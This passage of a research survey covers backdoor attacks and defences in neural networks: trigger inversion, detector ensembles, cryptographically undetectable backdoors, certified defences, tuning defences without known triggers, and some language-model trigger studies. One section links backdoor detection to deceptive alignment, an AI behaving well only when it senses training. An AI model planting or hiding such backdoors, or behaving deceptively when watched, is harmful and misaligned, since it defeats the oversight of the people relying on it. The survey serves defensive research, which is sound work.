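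The angle is a poorer predictor of whether a backdoor can be removed. NAD removed the Instagram and WaNet backdoors, which have angles of 62° and 65°, but left SIG and Lira, at 72° and 73°, almost intact. Lira scores highly on both linearity and angle, so neither explains why it survived. Zhang and colleagues write that the six attacks with low linearity all have angles below 65°, but their measurements put SIG at 72° and WaNet just above 65°.

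Their better evidence comes from changing an attack while keeping its trigger. Restricting a patch to one source class reduced the angle from 79° to about 50°, and the ASR after NAD rose from 1% to between 12% and 43%. But the angle cannot be the whole explanation, because NAD did worst on the model with the middle angle of the three.

A defender cannot measure either property without triggered images, so the two scores are useful for designing a varied set of test attacks but not for choosing a defence against an unknown attack.

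### When poisoned and clean examples do not separate

Spectral Signatures and several later defences rely on poisoned examples forming their own group in feature space. Qi and colleagues asked whether an attacker who controls only some of the training data can prevent this. They designed poisoned examples that force the model to combine the trigger with the ordinary content of the image, so the trigger no longer dominates the features.

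One version of the attack used a blended picture and the other used patches. Each gave the attacker's label to 150 images, 0.3% of CIFAR-10. Their separation scores were 0.11 and 0.09, compared with 0.26–0.47 for the six standard attacks. SPECTRE, a stronger defence related to Spectral Signatures, removed at least 96% of the poison from every standard attack but only 7% and 0% from the new ones. After retraining on the cleaned data, the ASR was still 69% for the blended picture and 95% for the patches.

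Separation is therefore common but not inevitable. Even without a defence, the blended version of the attack had an ASR of only 76.5%, compared with 89% for ordinary Blend. The attack also became easier to detect when the researchers used about 1,000 poisoned images. They could still see some difference between poisoned and clean images when they used the true labels to draw the best dividing line through the features. The main results are for a ResNet-20, in which poisoned examples tend to separate less than in a ResNet-18, but SPECTRE caught all six standard attacks in the ResNet-20.

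### Searching in more than one space

Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern in the pixels. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, extended the search to triggers that are simple only after the image has been converted into another form. A colour filter, for example, changes every pixel by a different amount but may be a small, fixed change in a suitable representation. They describe a triggered image as

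x′ = φ⁻¹( (1 − m) · φ(x) + m · t )

where φ converts the image, m and t are the mask and pattern, and φ⁻¹ converts the result back. If φ does nothing, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. UNICORN learns φ and φ⁻¹ with two neural networks while it searches for m and t. So much freedom could produce almost any change, so the method imposes four limits:

- Converting an image and back must leave it almost unchanged.
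- The mask may cover at most 10% of the new representation.
- The triggered image must look similar to the original.
- A small part of the model's features must be enough to produce the target class, whatever image the remaining features come from.

The last limit reflects how a backdoor overrides the rest of the image. In one network, the reconstructed triggers worked on 94% of images with this limit and 65% without it.

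Across eight attacks and nine network architectures, UNICORN's reconstructed triggers worked on 95.6% of images on average. On a ResNet-18, Neural Cleanse's triggers worked on 92% of images for patches, compared with almost 100% for UNICORN's. Neural Cleanse's triggers worked on only 62% of images for a warping attack and 56% for an attack that reduces the number of colours, while UNICORN's exceeded 99% on both. UNICORN needed only ten clean images per class.

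These success rates come from models with a known backdoor, so they do not rule out that the search would find an equally effective pattern in a clean model. UNICORN's four spaces also leave out sample-specific triggers and objects such as sunglasses. When Abad, Krček and colleagues tested UNICORN independently, it missed working Narcissus backdoors.

Searches for text triggers have similar gaps. *CSO-LLM* (2026) compares a new inversion method for language models with several older ones. Some of the older methods recovered the single token "mb" in some settings, but they did far worse on the phrase "Tell me seriously". The researchers could not test one older method on "mb" because the list it searches does not include that token.

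Widening the search also raises more false alarms. A clean model may have learned shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. *DeBackdoor* (2025) found that when the search allowed larger triggers, it could reach an ASR near 100% even on clean models. In a model that read handwritten digits, many digits needed only a small alteration to look like an 8. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) searched for realistic objects that act as triggers, and flagged nearly all of ten poisoned networks but also half of ten clean ones. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) reports that MM-BD, a detector intended to work for any trigger pattern, has a high false-alarm rate on datasets with few classes.

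### Working from the target class

A repair does not have to reconstruct the trigger if it can make the target class harder to reach. Amula, Samavedam and colleagues, in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (2025), do this by fine-tuning the suspect model on a small set of clean images, about 5% of the training data:

1. Compute a prototype P_c for each class c, which is roughly the average of the activations for its images at a late layer.
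2. Draw an arrow from each class to the target class t: V_c = P_t − P_c.
3. Fine-tune the model to minimise (ordinary loss) + λ · (cosine of the angle between V_c and the direction in which the image departs from its own prototype).

The cosine is high when an image of one person differs from that person's prototype in the direction of the target person. Penalising a high cosine should weaken the features that move images towards the target, including those the trigger uses. The defence assumes that the trigger pushes activations roughly along V_c. The researchers confirmed this for the last layers of a ResNet-18.

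They describe it as the first successful defence against semantic triggers. They tested it on photographs of ten celebrities at a time, with real sunglasses, one digital tattoo or several digital masks as the trigger. The table gives clean accuracy followed by ASR. FT-SAM is a rival fine-tuning method.

| Trigger | No defence | Prototype defence | Prototype defence, target unknown | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
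| Sunglasses | 93% / 86% | 72% / 5% | 63% / 2% | 89% / 26% |
| Tattoo | 78% / 72% | 87% / 2% | 74% / 4% | 92% / 9% |
| Masks | 69% / 100% | 63% / 3% | 54% / 0.4% | 76% / 48% |

The reduction in ASR is impressive, especially for sunglasses and masks, whose appearance varies from photograph to photograph. But the sunglasses defence reduced clean accuracy by more than 21 points, which would make most face-recognition systems unusable. The main version also requires the defender to know the target class. Amula and colleagues suggest using Neural Cleanse to find it, but a semantic trigger may not have the small mask that Neural Cleanse looks for. A version that treats each class in turn as the target avoids this problem but lowers clean accuracy by another 8 to 12 points.

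A third version uses a reconstructed trigger to estimate the arrows. The ASR for masks was still 57%, which suggests that the reconstruction missed what the masks have in common. The main version is also promising for other triggers. It reduced WaNet's ASR on CIFAR-10 from 98% to 2% and worked against an adaptive attack that hides poisoned images among clean ones.

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) tested models after defences had reduced the original trigger's ASR to chance. They searched for other small image changes that led to the target class through the same direction in feature space, and these still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Small, optimised changes can mislead clean models too, so the success rate is weaker evidence than the fact that these changes moved the features in the same direction as the original trigger. If the finding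 holds, a low ASR on the known trigger does not show that a repair has removed the backdoor.

### Combining specialised defences

If no single method covers every trigger, defenders can use several. Abbasi and colleagues recommend layered defences, and Reese and colleagues advise organisations to combine model testing with checks on data, provenance and the model's behaviour in use. How much coverage this adds depends on whether the methods fail on different triggers.

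Zhang and colleagues tested three detectors that examine a finished model on CIFAR-10. Neural Cleanse flagged 7 of the 14 attacks, a later inversion method called Pixel flagged 8, and ABS, which stimulates individual neurons, flagged 6. Together they flagged 9, only one more than Pixel alone. All three missed the sample-specific trigger, WaNet, SIG, Reflection and Composite. SPECTRE, which analyses the features of the training data, found at least 80% of the poison in four of those five attacks and none in Reflection. A defender with the training data therefore gains a lot by adding a different kind of method, but a defender with only the finished model cannot run SPECTRE.

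False alarms accumulate as well. Suppose a defender runs five detectors, each with a false-alarm rate of 5%, and rejects any model that at least one of them flags. If their errors are independent, the share of clean models rejected is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%

If the detectors always make the same mistakes, their combined false-positive rate stays at 5%, but they probably miss the same backdoors too. If their errors are independent, the defender would have to set each detector's false-positive rate to about 1% to keep the combined rate at 5%, which makes each detector less sensitive.

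Requiring three of the five detectors to agree would cut false alarms to about 0.1%, but it defeats the purpose of using specialists, because the vote would miss nearly every backdoor that only one of them can recognise. Suppose only one detector can recognise a sunglasses trigger, and it always does. The vote would flag a model with that backdoor only if at least two of the other four detectors raised false alarms, which happens for about 1.4% of models.

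Reese and colleagues tested combined detectors on nine rounds of the TrojAI competition. In each round, they trained a second model to combine the confidence scores of 5 to 20 detectors. An ensemble beat every individual detector in all nine rounds on the models used to fit the combination, but was best in only five rounds on held-out models. In the eighth round, one ensemble's error score on held-out models was 0.70, slightly worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by answering "50% likely" every time. The best individual detector scored 0.40.

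The ensembles were probably overfitted, and the detectors' scores were also strongly correlated, with an average correlation between 0.68 and 0.87 depending on the round and the set of models. This is partly because the study counted each team's successive submissions as separate detectors. A follow-up analysis found particular benefits in combining detectors from different teams, which fits the view that the variety of detectors matters more than their number.

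Combining repairs raises a different problem, because each one changes the model. Zhang and colleagues also applied four repairs separately to a clean CIFAR-10 model. Fine-pruning lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, NAD by 1.9, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) by 4.5 and SEAM, an unlearning method, by 1.2. If the losses added up, a model that never had a backdoor would lose 9.6 points from using all four. Some of the losses may overlap, but a repair could also undo part of the previous one or change the features that the next one relies on. The defender would gain some coverage. For example, ANP removed the SIG backdoor that NAD did not remove, but both failed against Reflection and Composite.

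A varied set of probes can still have an unnoticed gap. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes probes for text triggers that cover formal citations, internet standards, security frameworks, role-play and claims of authority. They would catch every backdoor planted with a trigger that cites an internet standard, because the model had learned to respond to one rare token and to similar references. They would miss almost all backdoors planted with another trigger that had no such token, because only close variants of the full phrase activated those backdoors.

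## What theory says about a fully general defence

Theoretical results show that no detector can cover every possible backdoor, so a defender can keep adding detectors and still miss a trigger. Other results prove that a defence works, but each depends on a restriction on the attacker, the data or the kind of model. They also concern different tasks, since a defender may want to detect a backdoor, reconstruct its trigger or stop it from working.

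### When the trigger is also a natural feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj and colleagues planted a backdoor in an ImageNet classifier by pasting computer-generated hats onto training photographs of cats. The labels stayed correct and the pictures looked fairly realistic, but adding a hat to any other image pushed the trained model towards "cat". Sometimes an attacker doesn't have to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model predict "tennis ball", and antlers push CIFAR-10 models towards "deer". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) argues that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data.

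These examples lead to an argument against a fully general detector. Suppose an attacker adds cats in hats to a dataset, while someone else honestly collects exactly the same pictures. Any detector must classify both datasets the same way, so it is wrong about one of them. Only an assumption about natural data or about attackers can justify choosing one classification over the other. The argument applies only to detection. A defender who wants a model to ignore hats doesn't need to know who put them there, although removing a natural feature may make the model less accurate.

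### A theorem about universal detectors

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a related limit. In the paper's model, clean training examples come from a distribution P₀, and the attacker replaces some of them with examples from another distribution, P_b. The detector has to decide whether any examples were replaced. Its error is the average of its false-alarm rate and its miss rate, so guessing gives an error of 50%.

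A universal detector must keep its error below some level α for every pair of distributions that differ enough, which Pichler and colleagues define as a total variation distance of at least 1 − β. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same example.

They give the detector more than a real defender would have, namely the whole training set and exact knowledge of P₀. Even so, if β is above zero and there are infinitely many possible examples, no detector can guarantee to beat guessing. If there are K possible examples, the training set must have at least this many:

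N ≥ −L/2 + √(L²/4 + (βK − 1)·L), where L = ln(1/(2α))

The argument resembles the birthday problem. Suppose clean examples are equally likely to be any of K possibilities, and the attacker draws from a secret random subset of βK of them. Until some example appears twice, a sample from the subset looks like a sample from the whole. Repeats are unlikely until N is around √(βK). A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255, so K is 256³⁰⁷². With β = 0.01, even an error of 25% would require a training set of at least 10³⁶⁰⁰ examples.

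The theorem rules out a detector that works for all data and all attacks. A good detector for photographs could still exist, because photographs are not arbitrary patterns of pixels. Detection is also possible if clean and poisoned examples never overlap, because a detector that knows the clean distribution P₀ can then flag anything P₀ could not have produced. Pichler and colleagues conclude that every detector relies on some knowledge of the attacker, whether or not its designers state it.

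### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a malicious company that trains a model for a client and keeps a secret key. Their first construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of the key can produce:

1. Treat part of each input as a message and the rest, such as the least significant digits, as a possible signature.
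2. Add a signature checker to the model.
3. If the signature is valid, output whatever the attacker wants. Otherwise, output the original model's answer.

Someone without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ, so a defender who can only query the model has no practical way to detect the backdoor. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. However, the construction is not designed to hide the checker from someone who reads the weights.

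The second construction is undetectable even to a white-box defender, but it covers a much narrower class of models. One version has a single hidden layer and classifies an input x by the sign of

Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

An honest trainer draws the vectors gᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ. The attacker draws vectors whose dot product with a secret vector k is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign and therefore the model's answer. Distinguishing these vectors from honestly drawn ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. The attacker can follow the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers.

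Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to convert any network into a slightly larger one that gives the same answers and that gradient descent cannot change. A defender might notice that the weights do not change, but the backdoor would still be there.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box proof covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Later researchers extended the proof to arbitrary networks using program obfuscation, which is still impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a backdoor for modern networks that defeated weight-based defences, but proves it undetectable only in an idealised setting.

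*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives the strongest extension to deep networks. It requires the first layer to be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers to roughly preserve distances, and the inputs to be whole numbers in a limited range. The trainer plants a secret vector z such that the model gives almost the same output for x and x + z. Even a detector with unlimited computing power can barely distinguish this model from an honestly trained one, because honestly trained models also have such vectors. However, the trainer knows one, and nobody else can find one efficiently under standard cryptographic assumptions.

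This backdoor makes different inputs look alike, so it is less flexible than one that can force any chosen answer. The guarantee also requires heavy compression. If the first layer reduces n numbers to m, the bound on a detector's advantage over guessing is about √(m/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. To keep the bound below 1% for a 224 by 224 colour image, the layer would have to reduce 150,528 numbers to about 15.

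### Attackers who can only poison the data

These constructions require the attacker to control the random numbers or the weights. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot achieve the same secrecy. The model has to use labelled examples to learn the rule that separates triggered inputs from others, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can repeat the training and recover the rule about as accurately. If the rule is too hard for any efficient method to learn, the attacker can't plant it either.

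Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When learning the rule meant solving a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

The defender needs examples that are representative of the attacker's inputs, and must know which ones contain the trigger. These are hard to get, and someone who has just downloaded a model has none. The result is more useful after an attack, when the logs may contain triggered inputs. It is about reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting or removing the backdoor, and it does not cover attacks that optimise the poisoned inputs themselves.

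### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues follow their argument about natural features with an assumption that makes detection possible. For any feature, let g(k) be the model's average score for the given label on examples with that feature, after training on k other examples that have it. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A successful backdoor must be strong for some k, because g is low without poisoned examples and high once the attack works. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is stronger than any other feature that appears in the same number of examples. If it weren't, some natural feature would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no basis for singling out the attacker's.

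Their method has three steps:

1. Train many models on random halves of the dataset, and estimate how much each example's presence affects the prediction for every other example.
2. Search for groups of examples that strongly support one another's labels.
3. Remove the examples that appear most often in these groups, then retrain.

The best group of the right size is provably exactly the poisoned set if the trigger is stronger by a large enough margin and the effects of individual examples add up almost linearly. Finding the best group is intractable in general, so the defence uses an approximate search that the proof doesn't cover.

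In eight tests on CIFAR-10, the method raised accuracy on triggered images from 11–76% to 83–85% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 points. Each test required training 100,000 models. In one test, where 5% of the data was poisoned, the assumption failed at first. Half the dataset already contained so much poison that adding more had no effect, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data solved the problem, but the researchers diagnosed it by looking at the poisoned examples, which a real defender could not have identified.

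### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare their approach to handwashing, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. They make an assumption about how the correct labels depend on the inputs. The suspect model only needs good average accuracy, which the defender can check.

In the simplest case, the correct label is a linear function of the input. Suppose the attacker has chosen an input x* on which the model gives a malicious answer. The defender can correct it as follows:

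1. Choose two random points on a line through x*, in such a way that each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input.
2. Ask the model for its answers at both points.
3. Extend the straight line through these answers to x*.
4. Repeat many times and take the median.

If the points lie 4 and 6 units from x* on the same side and the model answers 13 and 17, the line through them rises by 2 per unit and gives 5 at x*. The model's own answer at x* does not affect this result. The attacker cannot corrupt most of the random points without ruining the model's average accuracy.

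Randomised smoothing, which averages the model's answers for noisy copies of the input, is less secure because an attacker can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of x*. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also analysed a smoothing defence, which works only if the defender knows a limit on how far the trigger moves the input.

The linear method is far from a defence for image classifiers, because their labels are not linear functions of the pixels. It also magnifies the suspect model's errors. It guarantees an answer within δ of the ideal one only if the suspect model is accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs, where n is the number of input values. For a 224 by 224 colour image, that means the model's error must be about three million times smaller than δ.

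Another method repairs the whole model when every input value is +1 or −1. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of the input values. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues assume that each weight in the correct function is either zero or at least τ in size. If the suspect model is accurate enough, each of its weights is within τ/3 of the correct one. Its weights are then at least 2τ/3 in size for products that belong in the correct function and at most τ/3 for the rest. The defender can find the products that belong by querying the model, then estimate their weights afresh from clean data, which leaves the attacker almost no influence on the result.

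This covers shallow decision trees if all inputs are equally likely. Some restriction on the data distribution is unavoidable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use an earlier theorem to show that, for arbitrary distributions, querying the suspect model is in general no better than learning from random examples.

### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who only has to recognise the trigger when it arrives. They define a game:

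1. The attacker chooses a data distribution and an honest function f from a known class.
2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a function f* from the same class that disagrees with f at x* but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The random draw is essential. If the attacker could choose the trigger, planting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy.

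A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the class's VC dimension (the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination). The defender labels a random sample of inputs with the suspect function, keeping the sample small enough that it probably contains no altered inputs. The defender then uses these labels to predict the output for the input being checked, repeats this with new samples, and raises an alarm if most predictions differ from the suspect function's output.

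The proof puts the chance of failure at no more than about 15dε. If d for a ResNet-18 were 11 million, the same as its number of weights, a bound of 1.5% would require a backdoor that changed no more than one answer in 11 billion.

A defender with realistic computing power can still win for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. For general programs of moderate size, such a defender loses if secure obfuscation is possible, because the attacker can hide the altered answer in scrambled code.

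Decision trees show that defence can be easier than learning. Suppose all inputs are equally likely, a tree has 1,000 leaves, and the backdoor changes fewer than one in 2⁴⁰ answers. The honest and backdoored trees disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves as x*. The depths of those leaves therefore add up to more than 40, so at least one leaf is deeper than 20. A random input reaches such a deep leaf in the honest tree less than 0.1% of the time. The defender can raise an alarm whenever an input reaches a leaf deeper than 20.

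The trigger in this game is one random input, so the theorems don't directly cover a sticker that an attacker designs to work on any image. Christiano and colleagues study the game as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system would behave well only when it detected signs of being in training. They acknowledge that the trigger need not be random in that case. They see more promise in defences that inspect how a function computes its output, as the decision-tree defence does, but have few examples of them.

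### What a defence can promise

The positive results are compatible with the impossibility results because they change the task or restrict the attack. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues' defence does not determine whether the model has a backdoor. Christiano and colleagues give the defender a specific input to judge and do not let the attacker choose the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues' detector only has to find the strongest feature. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) similarly concludes that, in its model, a learning problem's vulnerability to attack depends on the data, the class of functions and the changes the attacker may make to inputs.

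A claim that a defence is general should therefore state which class of attacks it covers and what assumption makes the defence possible. Some certified defences cover a broad class: they allow any trigger, provided the attacker alters only a limited number of training examples. One approach splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a vote. Suppose 250 models vote 150 to 100 for "stop". Each altered example affects only one model, so 24 altered examples can change at most 24 votes, and "stop" still wins by at least 126 to 124, whatever the trigger looks like. On CIFAR-10, however, each model learns from only 200 images, which lowers accuracy.

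Newer work aims to provide guarantees without this drawback. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents certificates for standard training methods. Within a stated class of attacks, these certificates are sound and complete, meaning they certify every safe case and no unsafe ones. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single training example.

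None of these guarantees helps someone who receives a finished model from an untrusted trainer. For that case, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers for training and require a proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The approach suits a client who is only renting computing power, because a client who relies on the trainer's expertise has no agreed procedure to check.

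## Choosing a defence's settings without knowing the trigger

Every practical defence has settings that the defender must choose. Without the trigger, they can measure the clean accuracy (CA) that each setting leaves but not the attack success rate (ASR), so they can't tell whether a setting stops the attack.

Defences also have many settings to choose. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) lists the extra settings that eight defences require. For UNICORN, a trigger-inversion method that searches in several spaces, the user has to set the length of the search, parameters for each of its four objectives, and the design and training of two additional networks. Trying every combination of three values for one parameter per objective already takes 81 runs, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger has no direct way to rank the results.

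### The setting with the best clean accuracy

Clean accuracy can be a misleading guide, as an experiment by Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) illustrates. In *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, they repair a backdoored model in two stages. They first train a copy to get clean images wrong, note which weights change most, and set those weights to zero in the original. They then fine-tune the original on clean images to restore its accuracy.

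The fine-tuning has a learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Lin and colleagues tried four values on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with a poisoning rate of 10%. The averages cover eight attacks:

| Learning rate | Average CA | Average ASR | ASR, BadNets | ASR, Blended | ASR, TrojanNN | ASR, WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79.4% | 6.7% | 4.2% | 0.6% | 32.9% | 1.5% |
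| 0.01 | 91.7% | 2.2% | 1.4% | 2.6% | 5.1% | 0.9% |
| 0.001 | 92.5% | 7.1% | 2.1% | 15.2% | 10.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.0001 | 91.8% | 15.4% | 4.9% | 29.3% | 21.1% | 0.3% |

A defender who chose the rate with the highest average CA would pick 0.001, which leaves more than three times as high an ASR as 0.01 does. The best rate, 0.01, ranks only third by CA, just behind 0.0001, which leaves an ASR of 15%. Against Blended, whose trigger is a faint overlaid picture, the CAs of the three lower rates are within 1.3 points of each other, but their ASRs range from 3% to 29%.

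Much of the backdoor that remains after the defence has come back during fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues examined four attacks more closely and found that zeroing the weights reduced the attack success rate to zero and clean accuracy to 81–83%. Fine-tuning then restored most of the accuracy and a little of the backdoor. In most of the eight attacks, small fine-tuning steps restored more of the backdoor, presumably because they keep the model closer to its old solution.

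The researchers could choose 0.01 because they had the triggers. They also had the triggers when they set up a rival method, RNP, and gave it 0.5% of the dataset as clean images instead of the usual 5% because it had defended poorly with 5%. This helped RNP, but few defenders would guess that a method works better with a tenth of the clean data.

### How sensitive the main defences are

Wu and colleagues varied one important setting for each of several defences in BackdoorBench, testing them against the BadNets and Blended attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a 5% poisoning rate. The pruning settings of Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), Channel Lipschitzness-based Pruning (CLP) and a third pruning method, EP, very strongly affected both attack success rate and clean accuracy. These methods delete neurons, so a poorly chosen threshold can either remove neurons the model needs or leave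 the backdoor in place.

Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) requires the defender to set β, which controls how closely the model must match its fine-tuned teacher. A high β severely reduced clean accuracy, while a low β did not remove the backdoor from the Blended attack. A defender who can measure only clean accuracy will notice the drop and lower β, which may leave the backdoor in place.

The results of Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) and I-BAU hardly changed with the setting that Wu and colleagues varied. This is encouraging, but ABL has at least three settings, and the experiment varied only one of them, against two attacks at a single poisoning rate.

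ABL's success depends heavily on the poisoning rate, because ABL makes the model unlearn the 500 training images with the lowest loss. Wu and colleagues checked those images under LC, a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. All 500 were poisoned at a poisoning rate of 10%, but none were at 5%, although 500 images picked at random would have included about 25 poisoned ones. With no poisoned images to unlearn, ABL's unlearning could not work at 5%.

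Wu and colleagues explain that the gap in loss between clean and poisoned images is larger at the higher rate. The size of the target class is probably a second reason. Each class in CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images, 10% of the total, so a clean-label attack at 10% alters every image in the target class. Any image ABL isolates from that class is therefore certain to be poisoned, whereas at 5% half of the class is still clean.

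The right strength for a repair can also depend on the poisoning rate. Against SIG, the attack that overlays stripes, ANP removed 328 neurons at 5% poisoning and 466 at 10%, so a fixed number of neurons would not have reproduced both results. Under LC, fine-tuning changed the model's activations much less at 5% than at 10%. Before the repair, the model poisoned at 5% already classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly and had little left to learn, compared with 92% for the model poisoned at 10%. The images that the second model misclassified may come largely from the target class, which it had never seen without the trigger.

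A defender who copies settings from a published experiment is assuming that their own data was poisoned at the same rate, which they usually cannot check.

### A score for consistency across datasets

Abad and colleagues proposed a number for how well a defence adapts to new datasets, the Mean Absolute Difference Score (MADS). For each experiment, meaning one combination of attack, model and poisoning rate, they take the defence's ASR on every dataset and compute

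MADS = average of |ASR on a dataset − mean ASR over all datasets|

The average covers all datasets and experiments. Suppose a defence leaves an ASR of 10% on MNIST, 40% on CIFAR-100 and 70% on ImageNet-1K. The mean is 40%, the three results are 30, 0 and 30 points away from it, and the score is 20.

A low score means that the ASR is consistent across datasets, whether it is high or low. A defence scores 0 if it does nothing and leaves the ASR at 100% on every dataset, or if it damages the model so badly that the model never predicts the attacker's class and the ASR is always 0%. In the experiments, only Trap and Replace, I-BAU and the proactive defensive backdoor (PDB) scored close to 0, and all three failed on ImageNet-1K.

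Differences between the attacks also affect the score. The clean-label attack Narcissus worked only on CIFAR-100, so even an undefended model, which has no defence settings, would score about 30 on this attack.

The scores reflect only default values, which is their main limitation for someone choosing a setting. A high MADS could mean that the defaults suit only one dataset, or that the method fails on the others whatever its settings. To measure sensitivity to a setting, a researcher has to vary it while keeping the dataset fixed.

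The most useful figure would be the range of ASRs among settings with similar clean accuracy, because a defender can't tell those settings apart. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, clean accuracy varies by at most two points across the three lower learning rates for both Blended and WaNet. Across the same rates, the ASR varies by 27 points for Blended and by less than one point for WaNet, so how much a setting matters can depend heavily on the trigger.

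### Thresholds from statistics and from clean data

Some designers express a setting in units that should mean the same thing for every model. Neural Cleanse, CLP and PRISM all measure a value's distance from the usual one in standard deviations or a similar unit. PRISM's threshold is about two standard deviations below the usual margin. If the margins follow a normal distribution, 2.3% of ordinary answers fall below this threshold on any dataset.

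Such defaults assume that ordinary values have roughly the expected distribution and that a backdoor lies outside it. They don't always transfer, even between two CNNs. Lin and colleagues ran CLP with BackdoorBench's recommended settings on two CIFAR-10 models with a BadNets backdoor. It left an ASR of 78% on a ResNet-18 and 7% on a VGG-19. Either the architecture or an unsuitable threshold could explain the difference. CA was about 90% in both cases, so a user would have had no warning that the repair had failed on the ResNet-18.

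The defender can instead measure the distribution on their own clean images, as the patch-processing defence for vision transformers does. The detector in Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023), *BaDExpert*, lends itself to the same treatment. It uses two altered copies of the suspect model:

1. Fine-tune one copy on clean images with deliberately wrong labels. This copy, the backdoor expert, loses its normal ability but keeps the backdoor.
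2. Fine-tune another copy on clean images with correct labels. It keeps its normal ability and loses part of the backdoor.
3. For each new input, take the suspect model's answer and divide the second copy's confidence in that answer by the expert's confidence in it.
4. Reject the input if the ratio is at or below a threshold.

For a clean picture of a dog, the two confidences might be 0.90 and 0.05, which gives a ratio of 18. For a triggered picture that the suspect model labels "dog", they might be 0.10 and 0.95, which gives about 0.1. A defender with 1,000 clean images could set the threshold at the tenth-lowest ratio and expect to reject about 1% of clean inputs. With only 100 images, the threshold for the same target would depend on the one image with the lowest ratio.

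Calibration assumes that the clean images resemble the inputs the model will receive. It controls the false alarm rate, but the share of triggered inputs the detector catches depends on how well the ratio separates them from clean ones. Xie and colleagues report that their detector can catch more than 97% of WaNet inputs on CIFAR-10 with a false alarm rate below 1%. The detector did much worse in CIFAR-100 tests by Abad and colleagues, who used its default settings.

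Some settings also cannot be calibrated this way. Xie and colleagues train the backdoor expert with a small learning rate of 0.0001 so that it loses its ability to do the normal task but keeps the backdoor. A defender can confirm that the expert now classifies clean images poorly, but cannot confirm that it still responds to the trigger without knowing what the trigger is.

### Clean accuracy as a budget

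When the defence is a repair, the defender can decide how much clean accuracy (CA) to give up and then use the strongest setting within that limit. In the experiment with four learning rates, average CA before the repair was 91.3%. A limit of one point rules out a learning rate of 0.1 and leaves 0.01 as the strongest setting, which is the best of the four. This rule does better than choosing the setting with the highest CA.

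It assumes that a stronger setting removes more of the backdoor. This held for Blended but not for TrojanNN. With a limit of 12 points, the defender would have chosen a rate of 0.1 and left TrojanNN with an ASR of 33%, compared with 5% at 0.01.

The rule also assumes that the repair reaches the backdoor before the budget runs out. Fine-pruning relies on this assumption because it removes the neurons that respond least to clean images until accuracy drops noticeably. In its original evaluation, it worked against a face-recognition backdoor triggered by sunglasses.

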